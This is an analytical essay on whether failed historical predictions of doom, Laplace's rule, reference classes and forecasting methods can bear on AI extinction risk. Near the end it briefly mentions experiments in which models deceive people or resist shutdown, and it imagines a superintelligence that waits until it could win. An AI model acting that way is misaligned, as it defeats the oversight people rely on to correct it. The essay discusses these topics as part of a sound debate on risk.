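Predictions of technological doom have a shorter history than the columnists suggest. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay that is itself sceptical of techno-apocalypses, finds no popular ones during the Industrial Revolution. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took little notice. The first such prediction to catch on came after 1918, when writers all over the West decided that the next war would destroy civilisation. Victorian doctors did worry that trains might drive passengers insane, but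 nobody expected trains to end the human race. Scares about trains, bicycles and coffee therefore don't count as failed predictions of the end of civilisation.

Lind (2026) thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, which he sees as a tool with different uses in different industries and not as one technology. The headline of his UnHerd article, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, sounds like the argument that past predictions of doom failed, but his complaint is about the response. Covid killed at least seven million people, so it is a poor example of a danger that never arrived. Lind may be right about most harms from AI, but much existing law works by punishing a company after its product has hurt someone, which doesn't help if the harm leaves nobody alive to sue.

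### Two predictions and what happened

Mueller quotes a British prime minister who said that when the next war came, European civilisation would be "wiped out". He presents this as a fear of chemical weapons, and notes that armies almost never used them in the Second World War. But Stanley Baldwin, who said this in November 1932, between two of his terms as prime minister, was talking about bombers. In the same speech he said that "the bomber will always get through".

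Baldwin was wrong about the outcome, since Europe rebuilt its cities within a generation, but he was right that the next war would be worse and that aircraft would attack civilians. An essay in Quillette (2026) puts the deaths at about 15 million in the First World War and 40 to 50 million in the Second. Palladium also credits the people who foresaw the bombing of cities, though it says they greatly overestimated its strategic effects. Dismissing Baldwin in 1932 as merely panicking would have been a bigger mistake than taking him literally.

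Mueller's other main case is nuclear war. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." No such war has happened in the nearly half a century since, so this prediction plainly failed. Mueller also cites Jonathan Schell, who told readers of his 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* that they would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. Mueller says neither happened. But Schell was describing a choice, and governments did partly disarm, cutting the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

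Mueller concludes that the international system has been "quite stable", but the absence of a war doesn't show how close one came. The record is less reassuring once it includes the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

### The rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Suppose people have made 20 predictions of the end of civilisation and none has come true. The chance that the next one does is (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), which is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent.

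Laplace derived the formula by assuming that the predictions share some unknown rate of coming true, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any results are seen. The chance of 20 failures in a row is then (1 − p) to the twentieth power. This is large when p is near zero and tiny when p is near one, so the 20 failures make low values much more credible than high ones. Averaging p over all its values, each weighted by its credibility, gives exactly 1 in 22. The answer isn't zero because higher values keep some credibility.

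The rule works only if every prediction on the list has the same chance of coming true and each is a separate test. Wells, Arnold Toynbee, Morgenthau and Schell were all worried about another world war, so counting them as four failures counts one long peace four times. The predictions also don't all have the same chance of being right, since some rest on a chemist's measurements and others on a preacher's vision. The rule also gives no way to tell whether any past case is enough like AI to belong on the list.

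Laplace's rule does rather well when the cases are alike. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. After 24 flights without a loss, the rule would have put the chance for the next flight at 1 in 26, or 3.8 per cent. Challenger broke apart on that flight, in January 1986. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 per cent, so the rule's estimate was too high but far closer than the managers'.

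The answer also depends heavily on how somebody counts.

| The list | Chance that the next prediction comes true |
|---|---|
| 20 predictions, all failed | 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent |
| 15 failed, after removing 5 disasters that people averted | 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent |
| 20 predictions, 1 of which came true | 2 in 22, or 9.1 per cent |
| 100 predictions, all failed | 1 in 102, or 1 per cent |
| 998 predictions, all failed | 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent |

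Under Laplace's rule, it would therefore take 998 separate failed predictions to bring the chance of doom down to 0.1 per cent on the record alone, and nobody has produced a list anywhere near that long. Twenty failures give roughly 5 per cent, which is what the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey and about 12 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. A critic can fairly object that the rule starts too high, since it gives the very first prediction of doom a 50 per cent chance and few people would. That is a good reason to go lower, but it comes from the critic's prior view and not from the failed predictions.

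Even if 4.5 per cent were right, it would not be a reason to ignore the danger, because people take precautions against much smaller chances of much smaller losses. The argument works against someone who claims that extinction is nearly certain, but does little against someone who puts the chance at 5 or 10 per cent and asks for precautions.

### What the list of failures leaves out

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. So any list of extinction predictions that people can read will contain no successes, however dangerous the past was. Defenders of the warnings conclude that the record is worthless as evidence.

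It is hard to believe that we can learn nothing about past dangers from having survived them. Suppose that each of 20 past dangers had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all 20 would be about 1 in 1,250. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 82 per cent. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how far this example applies to the survival of a whole species.

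The survivorship reply also covers fewer cases than its defenders think. Most of the failed predictions were about famines, wars or the collapse of industry, which would have left plenty of people to record them. Survivorship bias doesn't explain, for example, why Paul Ehrlich was wrong when he wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed millions, in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but not hundreds of millions.

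Another reply is that some predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. The ozone layer is the clearest example. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in fridges and spray cans would destroy it. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to phase the gases out in 1987. The layer is now slowly recovering. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten complained that people now cite the ozone layer as an example of experts warning about something that didn't happen.

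The millennium bug is harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. A writer in The Critic joked in 2023 that people who once expected stupid computers to end the world now expected clever ones to do it. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, which partly explains why so little went wrong. But another of Alexander's commenters had still expected trouble, because about half of small businesses had done nothing, and could not explain why there was so little. One answer was that those businesses used standard software that the sellers had already fixed. Countries that spent far less than the United States, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of the money probably went on a danger that was smaller than claimed.

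Without a comparison of that kind, "we averted it" can excuse any failed prediction. It helps to check whether the people who gave the warning said action would make a difference. Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and Morgenthau thought nothing could prevent the war, so neither can claim that his warning worked. Coxon's warning was different because he hoped American companies would agree to slow down.

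Readers easily mistake a warning for a prophecy. According to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, a New York Times essay on the climate, Covid and AI panics argues that people who project a rising trend towards disaster sound like prophets even when their whole purpose is to prevent it. The essay predicts that some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others.

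Mueller also says that today's alarmists are cagier than Morgenthau, because if everyone is still here in ten years, people who predicted a 10 per cent chance of extinction can boast that they were 90 per cent right. That boast would be wrong, since survival would count slightly against their forecast. But he is right that a single 10 per cent forecast is very hard to discredit, and Morgenthau, though mistaken, took a bigger risk of being proved wrong.

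### The coffeepocalypse

Scott Alexander made the best-known attack on this objection in an Astral Codex Ten post. He was responding to an online argument that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine. Alexander called this the coffeepocalypse argument and compared it to reasoning that AI must be a fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish. He wrote that anyone who thinks one false alarm proves anything has forgotten that some alarms are true.

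Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument. Perhaps the coffee story is meant to remind people of other panics, such as those over marijuana or violent video games, so that they conclude that panics are usually false. But people have also ignored real dangers, and his examples include tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before 1914. Anyone who dismisses a warning as "probably another panic" would need to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done this or could. He admits that insisting on such a count would rule out most ordinary argument.

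Alexander noticed that people on his own side of the debate also argue from single examples. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander once enjoyed this example, but one expert's mistake about what is impossible doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, just as one harmless drink doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. Experts have also correctly said that perpetual motion machines are impossible.

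Coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. The rulers who tried to suppress coffee houses feared that people would plot revolutions in them, and Alexander notes that people did, in England in the 1680s and in France a century later. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, makes a similar case for several other warnings that people now mock, such as the fears that machines would put textile workers out of work and that television would damage reading. These cases weaken the claim that the worriers were fools, but they also show that a society can survive much of what they feared, as it did when the handloom weavers lost their living.

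Alexander's readers gave a better defence of the argument than he did. One suggested that people use a rule that most threats don't come true when somebody profits from announcing them. Another thought that the point is about prediction in general, because people rarely predict the disasters that happen, and most of the disasters they do predict never occur. Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, try to separate accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones by their features, such as whether the people who worry propose anything that others could do. That would be more useful than a list of failures if somebody chose the features before looking at the outcomes, since anyone who already knows which predictions failed can find something they had in common.

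Together, these suggestions make a respectable argument, though a narrower one than the columnists want. The list of failed predictions shows that alarm by itself is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that many people are frightened in 90 per cent of cases where a new technology is very dangerous and in 60 per cent of cases where it isn't. A reader who began with a 1 per cent chance of danger should move to only about 1.5 per cent on hearing that many people are frightened. This is a good answer to somebody who says that AI must be dangerous because so many people are worried, but it doesn't address their reasons for worrying. Palladium also says that each prediction has an internal logic which people should judge apart from the trend.

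Physicists had to judge a prediction of doom before the first nuclear test in 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. The reassurance came from Hans Bethe's calculation that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, rather than from the fact that many earlier explosions had not ended the world.

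### A call to act from the same history

On 18 September 2026 Mueller approvingly quoted that morning's New York Times editorial. The editorial board had written that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to," and gave the control of nuclear weapons after 1945 as its example. Mueller took this as support for his view that the alarm is overdone. But the editorial, titled "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again," argued that people survived because they acted, so they should act on AI too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains the same tension. It calls nuclear war the model for today's "imaginary catastrophes", then says governments reduced the real nuclear danger by dismantling weapons.

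A critic in Prospect found the editorial too cheerful, and wrote that the phrase "once it decides to" is "doing rather a lot of work", because people have to feel that a danger is real before a society can decide to restrain a technology. The critic draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine, which he called the Promethean gap. The death of one child is easy to picture, and a photograph can show a ruined city, but nobody can photograph extinction. People in the nuclear age could remember Hiroshima, but with AI they would have to recognise the catastrophe without any memory of an earlier one.

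The history of arms control supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed their first test ban treaty in 1963, within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. But people have sometimes acted without a disaster or a near miss. In the 1970s biologists paused their own experiments on splicing genes from one species into another until they agreed on safety rules. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes what happened next in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor feared a plague from a planned Harvard laboratory. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, who held months of hearings and approved the research with safeguards. Nobody can say whether the rules prevented a plague or there was never going to be one. Either way, the rules were a small burden, and biotechnology companies settled in the city partly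 because they knew what the rules were.

A more recent case suggests when this kind of restraint works. In December 2024 scientists called for nobody to create mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all living things, because immune systems might not recognise them. The lead author had been working towards such cells. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the halt has held because the research community was small, no commercial money had gone into the work, no government had staked its position on getting there first, the pioneers were willing to stop, and the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain.

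AI does not meet most of these conditions. Researchers disagree about the harm, investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the companies, and the United States and China both want to win. Only the willingness of the pioneers has begun to change. *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026), published in Newsday, reports that in the first days of December 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft asked the American government to put limits on them. Dobie compares their appeal to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, and writes that treaties and fear of retaliation have managed that threat, "So far." He is scathing about executives who admit that their work could harm everyone but won't stop unless their rivals do. The mirror-life scientists were able to stop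 because they had no such rivals.

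## Whether precedent can judge a forecast of something unprecedented

Failed predictions of doom count against the AI warnings only if AI is like the dangers that people predicted before. Many defenders of the warnings deny that it is. They say nobody has ever built a machine more capable than people, so the past can't show what would happen if somebody did.

The argument that AI is unprecedented has a strong form and a modest one. In the strong form, precedent is irrelevant to a new kind of event, so nobody can use it to call extinction by AI unlikely. This is wrong. In the modest form, precedent gives a starting probability, which specific evidence about AI may then raise or lower. This is right, but it resolves less of the dispute than its defenders hope, because people disagree about both the starting probability and the evidence.

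### Why novelty is no defence by itself

The strong form of the argument that precedent cannot judge such a forecast has two premises, that superhuman AI would be a new kind of event and that past cases tell us nothing about new kinds of event. The clearest published statement of the first premise comes from two sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that extinction by AI is "an event like no other" and so has no reference class. Other people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

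They add that uniqueness is a matter of degree. No country had left the euro when Greece nearly did in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, states withdrawing from treaties and forced changes of currency. AI has less precedent than a Greek exit did, so the first premise is partly true.

Precedent can help in judging a forecast of something unprecedented, because such an event usually has many parts that have precedents. Nobody had landed on the Moon before July 1969, but NASA had tested nearly every part of the journey, so it had good reason to think it could land people there. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

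AI safety researchers also rely on the past. They expect misaligned goals because training has already produced behaviour that nobody intended, and they expect companies to cut corners because competing companies often have. Someone who believed the past was irrelevant would have no more reason to expect a disaster than a good outcome.

The strong form would also protect any forecast of an unprecedented event from criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them put the chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years at 80 per cent. Aliens have never landed, so under the strong form a critic couldn't say that this estimate is far too high. A preacher who predicts the date of the Last Judgement could use the same defence, and so could an investor who promises that AI will soon make everyone immortal. Readers can't believe all of these forecasts, so they need some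 way to choose among them.

The sceptics have a similar problem, because if no past case is evidence about extinction by AI, they aren't entitled to call it very unlikely either. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could distrust every estimate of the danger and still be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They had partly answered this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable in politics, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

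### The case for starting with precedent

In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume argued that a sensible person weighs testimony against experience, and believes a witness to a miracle only if it would be even stranger for the witness to be lying or mistaken. By that test, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon's warnings of September 2026 should move us only a little on their own, because it wouldn't be strange for sincere, clever people to be wrong about something that hasn't happened yet.

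But Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince was right to require very strong testimony, although the reports were true. Frost didn't contradict the prince's experience, Hume noted, because the prince had never lived in a cold country. People in Sumatra who have only seen liquid water can't be sure what it does in a Russian winter. Similarly, every machine so far has been less capable than people overall, so our experience with machines can't make anyone sure that a more capable one would be safe. Hume would advise demanding strong evidence for the danger without ruling it out.

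The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a more ambitious argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks we should be as modest about our place in time. He assumes that humanity will last about 300,000 years in total, including 50,000 still to come. A life of 100 years covers a tiny part of that, so he considers it very unlikely to overlap with the most important period. He also thinks that people naturally overrate their own time, and that the great advances, such as sanitation, electricity and vaccines, mostly came between about 1830 and 1970. He accepts that we could live in a special time, but says this would be "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

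A year later deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, wrote that tomorrow being more or less like today is "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". His favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project, which brilliant people expected to transform medicine within a few years, but the results were disappointing. He asks enthusiasts to show him changes as plain to see as those made by cars and electric light, instead of promising them.

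Predicting that tomorrow will be ordinary is usually right, but small daily risks add up. If an upheaval has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting on any given day, the chance that it starts within ten years is about 31 per cent. Waiting for proof is also a poor rule for a danger that might leave no survivors.

### What share of history a lifetime covers

Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, begins by checking the principle against events that have already happened. The closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably the false missile alarm of September 1983, and its biggest recent climate shock is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, though his method would have made each extremely unlikely. (deBoer also misplaced a decimal point. A hundred years is 0.033 per cent of 300,000, not 0.33.)

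Alexander explains the failure with an argument loosely adapted from Toby Ord. Some events, such as asteroid strikes, are equally likely in any year, and deBoer is right about those. The birth of the greatest playwright is more likely when more people are alive, and about 7 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. Inventions depend on technological and economic progress, which has been much faster lately. Annual world output grew from about $40 trillion at deBoer's birth to $120 trillion in 2024. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, since going from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. On that basis, he estimates that about 15 per cent of all progress happened in deBoer's lifetime, after allowing for the slowdown that deBoer describes.

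There have been two changes on the scale Alexander is asking about, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the 15 per cent to get a starting probability of about 30 per cent that another one happens in a given lifetime. Doubling the figures from the other two measures shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

| How history is divided | Share within one lifetime | Chance of another change as big as farming or industry |
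|---|---|---|
| By years | 0.03 per cent | 0.07 per cent |
| By the number of people who have lived | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| By technological and economic progress | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |

Alexander's choice is the best of the three for a question about technology, because inventors build on earlier inventions. But his 30 per cent is the chance of a great change, not a catastrophe, and farming and industry both left the world with more people. He tentatively suggests 7 per cent for an apocalypse, but admits that this isn't really the probability of one in our lifetime, since humanity might last millions of years and trillions more people might be born. His reply defeats deBoer's claim that the starting probability must be tiny, but doesn't establish a firm number.

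His post is the clearest statement of the modest form because he also warns against giving starting probabilities too much importance. He calls them "easy-come, easy-go". The chance that a random person is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but somebody who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. A commenter under deBoer's post made the same point about plane crashes, which happen about once in ten million departures. That rate is no longer reassuring once a wing has come off.

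In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which has funded much AI safety research, argues against the assumption that humanity could have an ordinary future. He thinks our civilisation could develop the means to spread rapidly through the galaxy this century. Many people find that absurd and would say it will take much longer. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he answers that even if it took 100,000 years, we would be some of the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy, which is also very strange. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that interviewed him, considered whether any option is less remarkable and concluded "not really".

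Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues that AI transforming the world within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds, partly because the alternatives are strange too. One alternative is that people never leave the solar system because the distances are too great, which is a confident claim about many thousands of years but not a strange one. Even if Karnofsky is right, this argument is little help in predicting when the change will come. If it were equally likely at any time in the next 100,000 years, the chance of it coming in the next ten would be 1 in 10,000. He therefore needs his other claim, that economic growth has sped up over the long run and would speed up again once machines could do human work.

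In a comment under *The basic argument for AI safety*, Richard Y Chappell suggests that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just made progress that surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. If only 20 decades in the whole future will be like that, and superintelligence arrives in one of them, the chance for each is 5 per cent instead of 1 in 10,000. Experts have been excited too early before, as when Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but a handful of false starts doesn't bring the chance back down to 1 in 10,000.

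### Technology, species or revolution

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that earlier technologies are a good precedent for AI. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and people adopting those products, which happens slowly. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have decades to notice and correct problems.

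Dean Ball explains in his 2026 essay *2023* that the two computer scientists use "normal" to mean a pattern of invention and spread that is wild and unpredictable but that people can still influence. They argue against comparisons of AI to a new species or a nuclear bomb, whose mere existence would change everything before anyone could react. Ball agrees, and complains that when he asks how a superintelligence would do something, safety advocates tend to answer that of course it could, because it's a superintelligence.

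That complaint is often fair, but Ball's favourite example supports the other side. He writes that the first people to have language seem to have quickly conquered everyone who didn't. He means this to show how much tools have helped us, and he calls us the descendants of the winners. Someone who worries about AI would point to the people who were conquered, since humans could end up in their position.

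Different reference classes therefore give very different answers, and each fits AI in some way.

| Reference class | What happened | How AI fits | How it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has caused human extinction | Companies build it, sell it and update it | Earlier tools didn't make plans or hide what they had done |
| A more capable species meets a less capable one | The less capable one often declined or died out | Capability matters, and the two may want the same resources | People choose how to train AI and can study it |
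| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Output and population grew, and many people lost their land or their trade | AI could do a large share of all work | People still did the work after both |

A reader who can't choose between the two comparisons can weight each by how likely it is to hold. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will turn out like earlier technologies, with a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that it will turn out like a more capable species, with a 30 per cent risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1 plus 0.1 × 30, or about 3.1 per cent. If the species comparison is only 1 per cent likely to hold, the total falls to about 0.4 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the totals happens to match the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Most of both totals comes from the species comparison,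 so people who disagree about extinction would do better to argue about whether AI systems will act like competitors with goals of their own.

Precedents are more useful for judging single steps in a scenario than the whole scenario. There is no reference class for a superintelligence taking over, but there are good ones for whether a complicated machine works on the first attempt. SpaceX's first rocket failed on its first three flights, and the company could learn from each. These failures support Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about having only one try, but engineers also test most systems many times on a smaller scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same to happen with AI.

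### How evidence moves a starting probability

A reader might start by giving the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe a 1 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 99. If the reader then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 10 to 99, and the probability rises to 10 ÷ 109, or about 9 per cent. The claim is still probably false, but it now deserves serious attention.

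The result depends just as much on where the reader started.

| Starting probability | After evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence a hundred times likelier if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent | 92 per cent |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence, make no mistake in the arithmetic, and still disagree because they started from different probabilities. One may think catastrophe more likely than not, while the other thinks worrying about it is a waste of time. But someone who starts at one in a million needs a reason for being so sure, and the table of lifetimes above shows how hard it is to get a number that low without treating the twenty-first century like any other.

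The factor of ten also needs defending. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because careless companies would have such accidents even if AI never became a threat to humanity. If such an incident had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now in a world heading for catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance in one that isn't, it only doubles the odds of catastrophe. To reach ten, the reader would need two or three more independent pieces of evidence as good as that one. Coxon and his colleagues cited the breach as a reason for their alarm, so a reader who counts both in full is counting some of the same evidence twice.

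### How people judged the atomic bomb beforehand

H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" into a novel in 1914, but for the next two decades most physicists thought nobody would ever get useful energy from the atom. In September 1933 newspapers quoted Ernest Rutherford calling the idea "moonshine", and in December 1934 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope Is Spiked by Einstein". Einstein had compared splitting atoms by bombardment to shooting at birds in the dark in a country with very few birds. He was right about the methods of the time, which used far more energy than they released.

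The evidence changed within a few months. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. By the spring, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split releases more than one new neutron, which could split other atoms. According to Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi had at first called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it. At the end of April 1939 The New York Times reported that physicists were arguing about whether a little uranium could wreck New York.

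Other experts went on judging by precedent. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". He did know a lot about explosives, but all the ones he knew were chemical, so they were the wrong reference class for a uranium bomb.

The atomic bomb is one case, chosen because it worked. In 1924 newspapers were just as excited about a British inventor, Harry Grindell Matthews, who said he had a death ray that could stop engines from a distance, but nothing came of it. Readers had no precedent for either weapon, and both sounded like something out of H. G. Wells. But Grindell Matthews wouldn't let the government test his ray properly, while other laboratories repeated the uranium experiments within weeks. Rutherford's low starting probability was reasonable in 1933, but anyone who still held to it by the summer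 of 1939 was ignoring the measurements.

AI is somewhere between the two. Outsiders can test the capabilities of released models and repeat many experiments in which models deceive people or resist being switched off. But they can't measure how a superintelligence would behave, and no experiment so far has settled that question the way the neutron counts settled the question of a chain reaction.

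### Numbers without a basis

Some critics accept that extinction is possible but object to putting a number on it. Steven Pinker's remark about "moods with decimal points" is one version of this objection. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10 per cent sounds scientific, "like he knows something we don't". Josh Marshall, who runs Talking Points Memo, compares the practice to a late-night dorm conversation in which one person is "an under 10% guy" and another puts the chance above 50%. He also links the practice to venture capital, where investors fund ten groups with fantastic plans because one of them might succeed.

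Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in the most detail. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. Insurers use past frequencies, such as how often similar drivers crash. Sherlock Holmes uses a model in one story, where he works out which plaster busts a suspect still has to search and so puts the chance of catching him that night at exactly two-thirds. Asteroid scientists combine the two, using thousands of observed small impacts and the physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Without any of these, people can only trust the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is true of AI forecasts.

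Critics found the reasoning in the 2022 tournament unimpressive. One forecaster imagined an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it didn't show on the graph. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, made much the same criticism in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She has written that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", although in the same passage she judges that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Even someone who thinks the numbers mean very little will find it hard not to see some as more sensible than others.

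Critics are right that these numbers are guesses, and newspapers should say so, but words aren't necessarily better. The phrase "remote possibility" hid a disagreement between Rabi and Fermi until Rabi asked for a number. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities also make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI. And a government that does nothing because the danger is "speculative" is also assuming a low probability, without having to defend it.

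Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event. In their 2026 repost of the essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that they mainly want policymakers to know that no tested model produced the figures. They advise choosing policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A commenter asked whether governments shouldn't also check that the policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

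Their most technical argument is that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that they never give any event less than 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions covering every level of probability, a common scoring method needs something like a hundred million questions to tell them apart.

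A researcher who suspects that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers can test this by asking only about rare dangers. If the forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance and those estimates are right, there is only a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happens. Finding 300 suitable questions would be hard but possible. The test still wouldn't prove much about extinction, since a person might judge the risk of dam failures well but not the risk from AI.

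A single figure also does not show what people are expected to do about the danger. Another commenter on the essay noted that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such clean baseline because people make it, and they make it more controllable partly because customers want that. "The future doesn't get predicted," Véliz writes, "it gets produced." Someone may put the chance of doom at 10 per cent because the danger is small, or because it is enormous and governments will probably deal with it. These two reasons call for opposite advice. It would help if researchers gave one figure for companies continuing as they are and another for a slowdown.

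Even a good probability may not be much use by itself. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) repeats a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford says they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. This is a good argument for scenarios like *AI 2027*, because readers can ask what they would do if events started to go that way.

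Some people also use the size of the disaster to make up for a weak probability. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other seems tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison works against someone who demands a ban on AI because of a one in a billion chance, but not against Hubinger, whose estimate is 10 per cent.

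### Ways to test the forecasts

Researchers can't score a forecast of extinction, but they can score forecasts of smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock works on, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses may well happen, which would let people check the estimates. For a disaster that kills about a billion people, the forecasters gave less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Scientists learn about huge asteroids from small ones in a similar way, but AI risk may not scale so smoothly, because a system clever enough to wait until it could win wouldn't cause a series of medium-sized disasters first.

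Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He keeps the rest for later dates partly out of respect for the view that AI is a normal technology, which is the modest form in practice. If 2027 ends without such a system, and nothing else has changed, he should move his median date from 2034 to about 2039 or explain why he hasn't.

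These forecasts are useful only if the milestone they predict matters. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but pointed out that the question defined parity by scores in graduate exams, which don't show whether AI can replace a worker.

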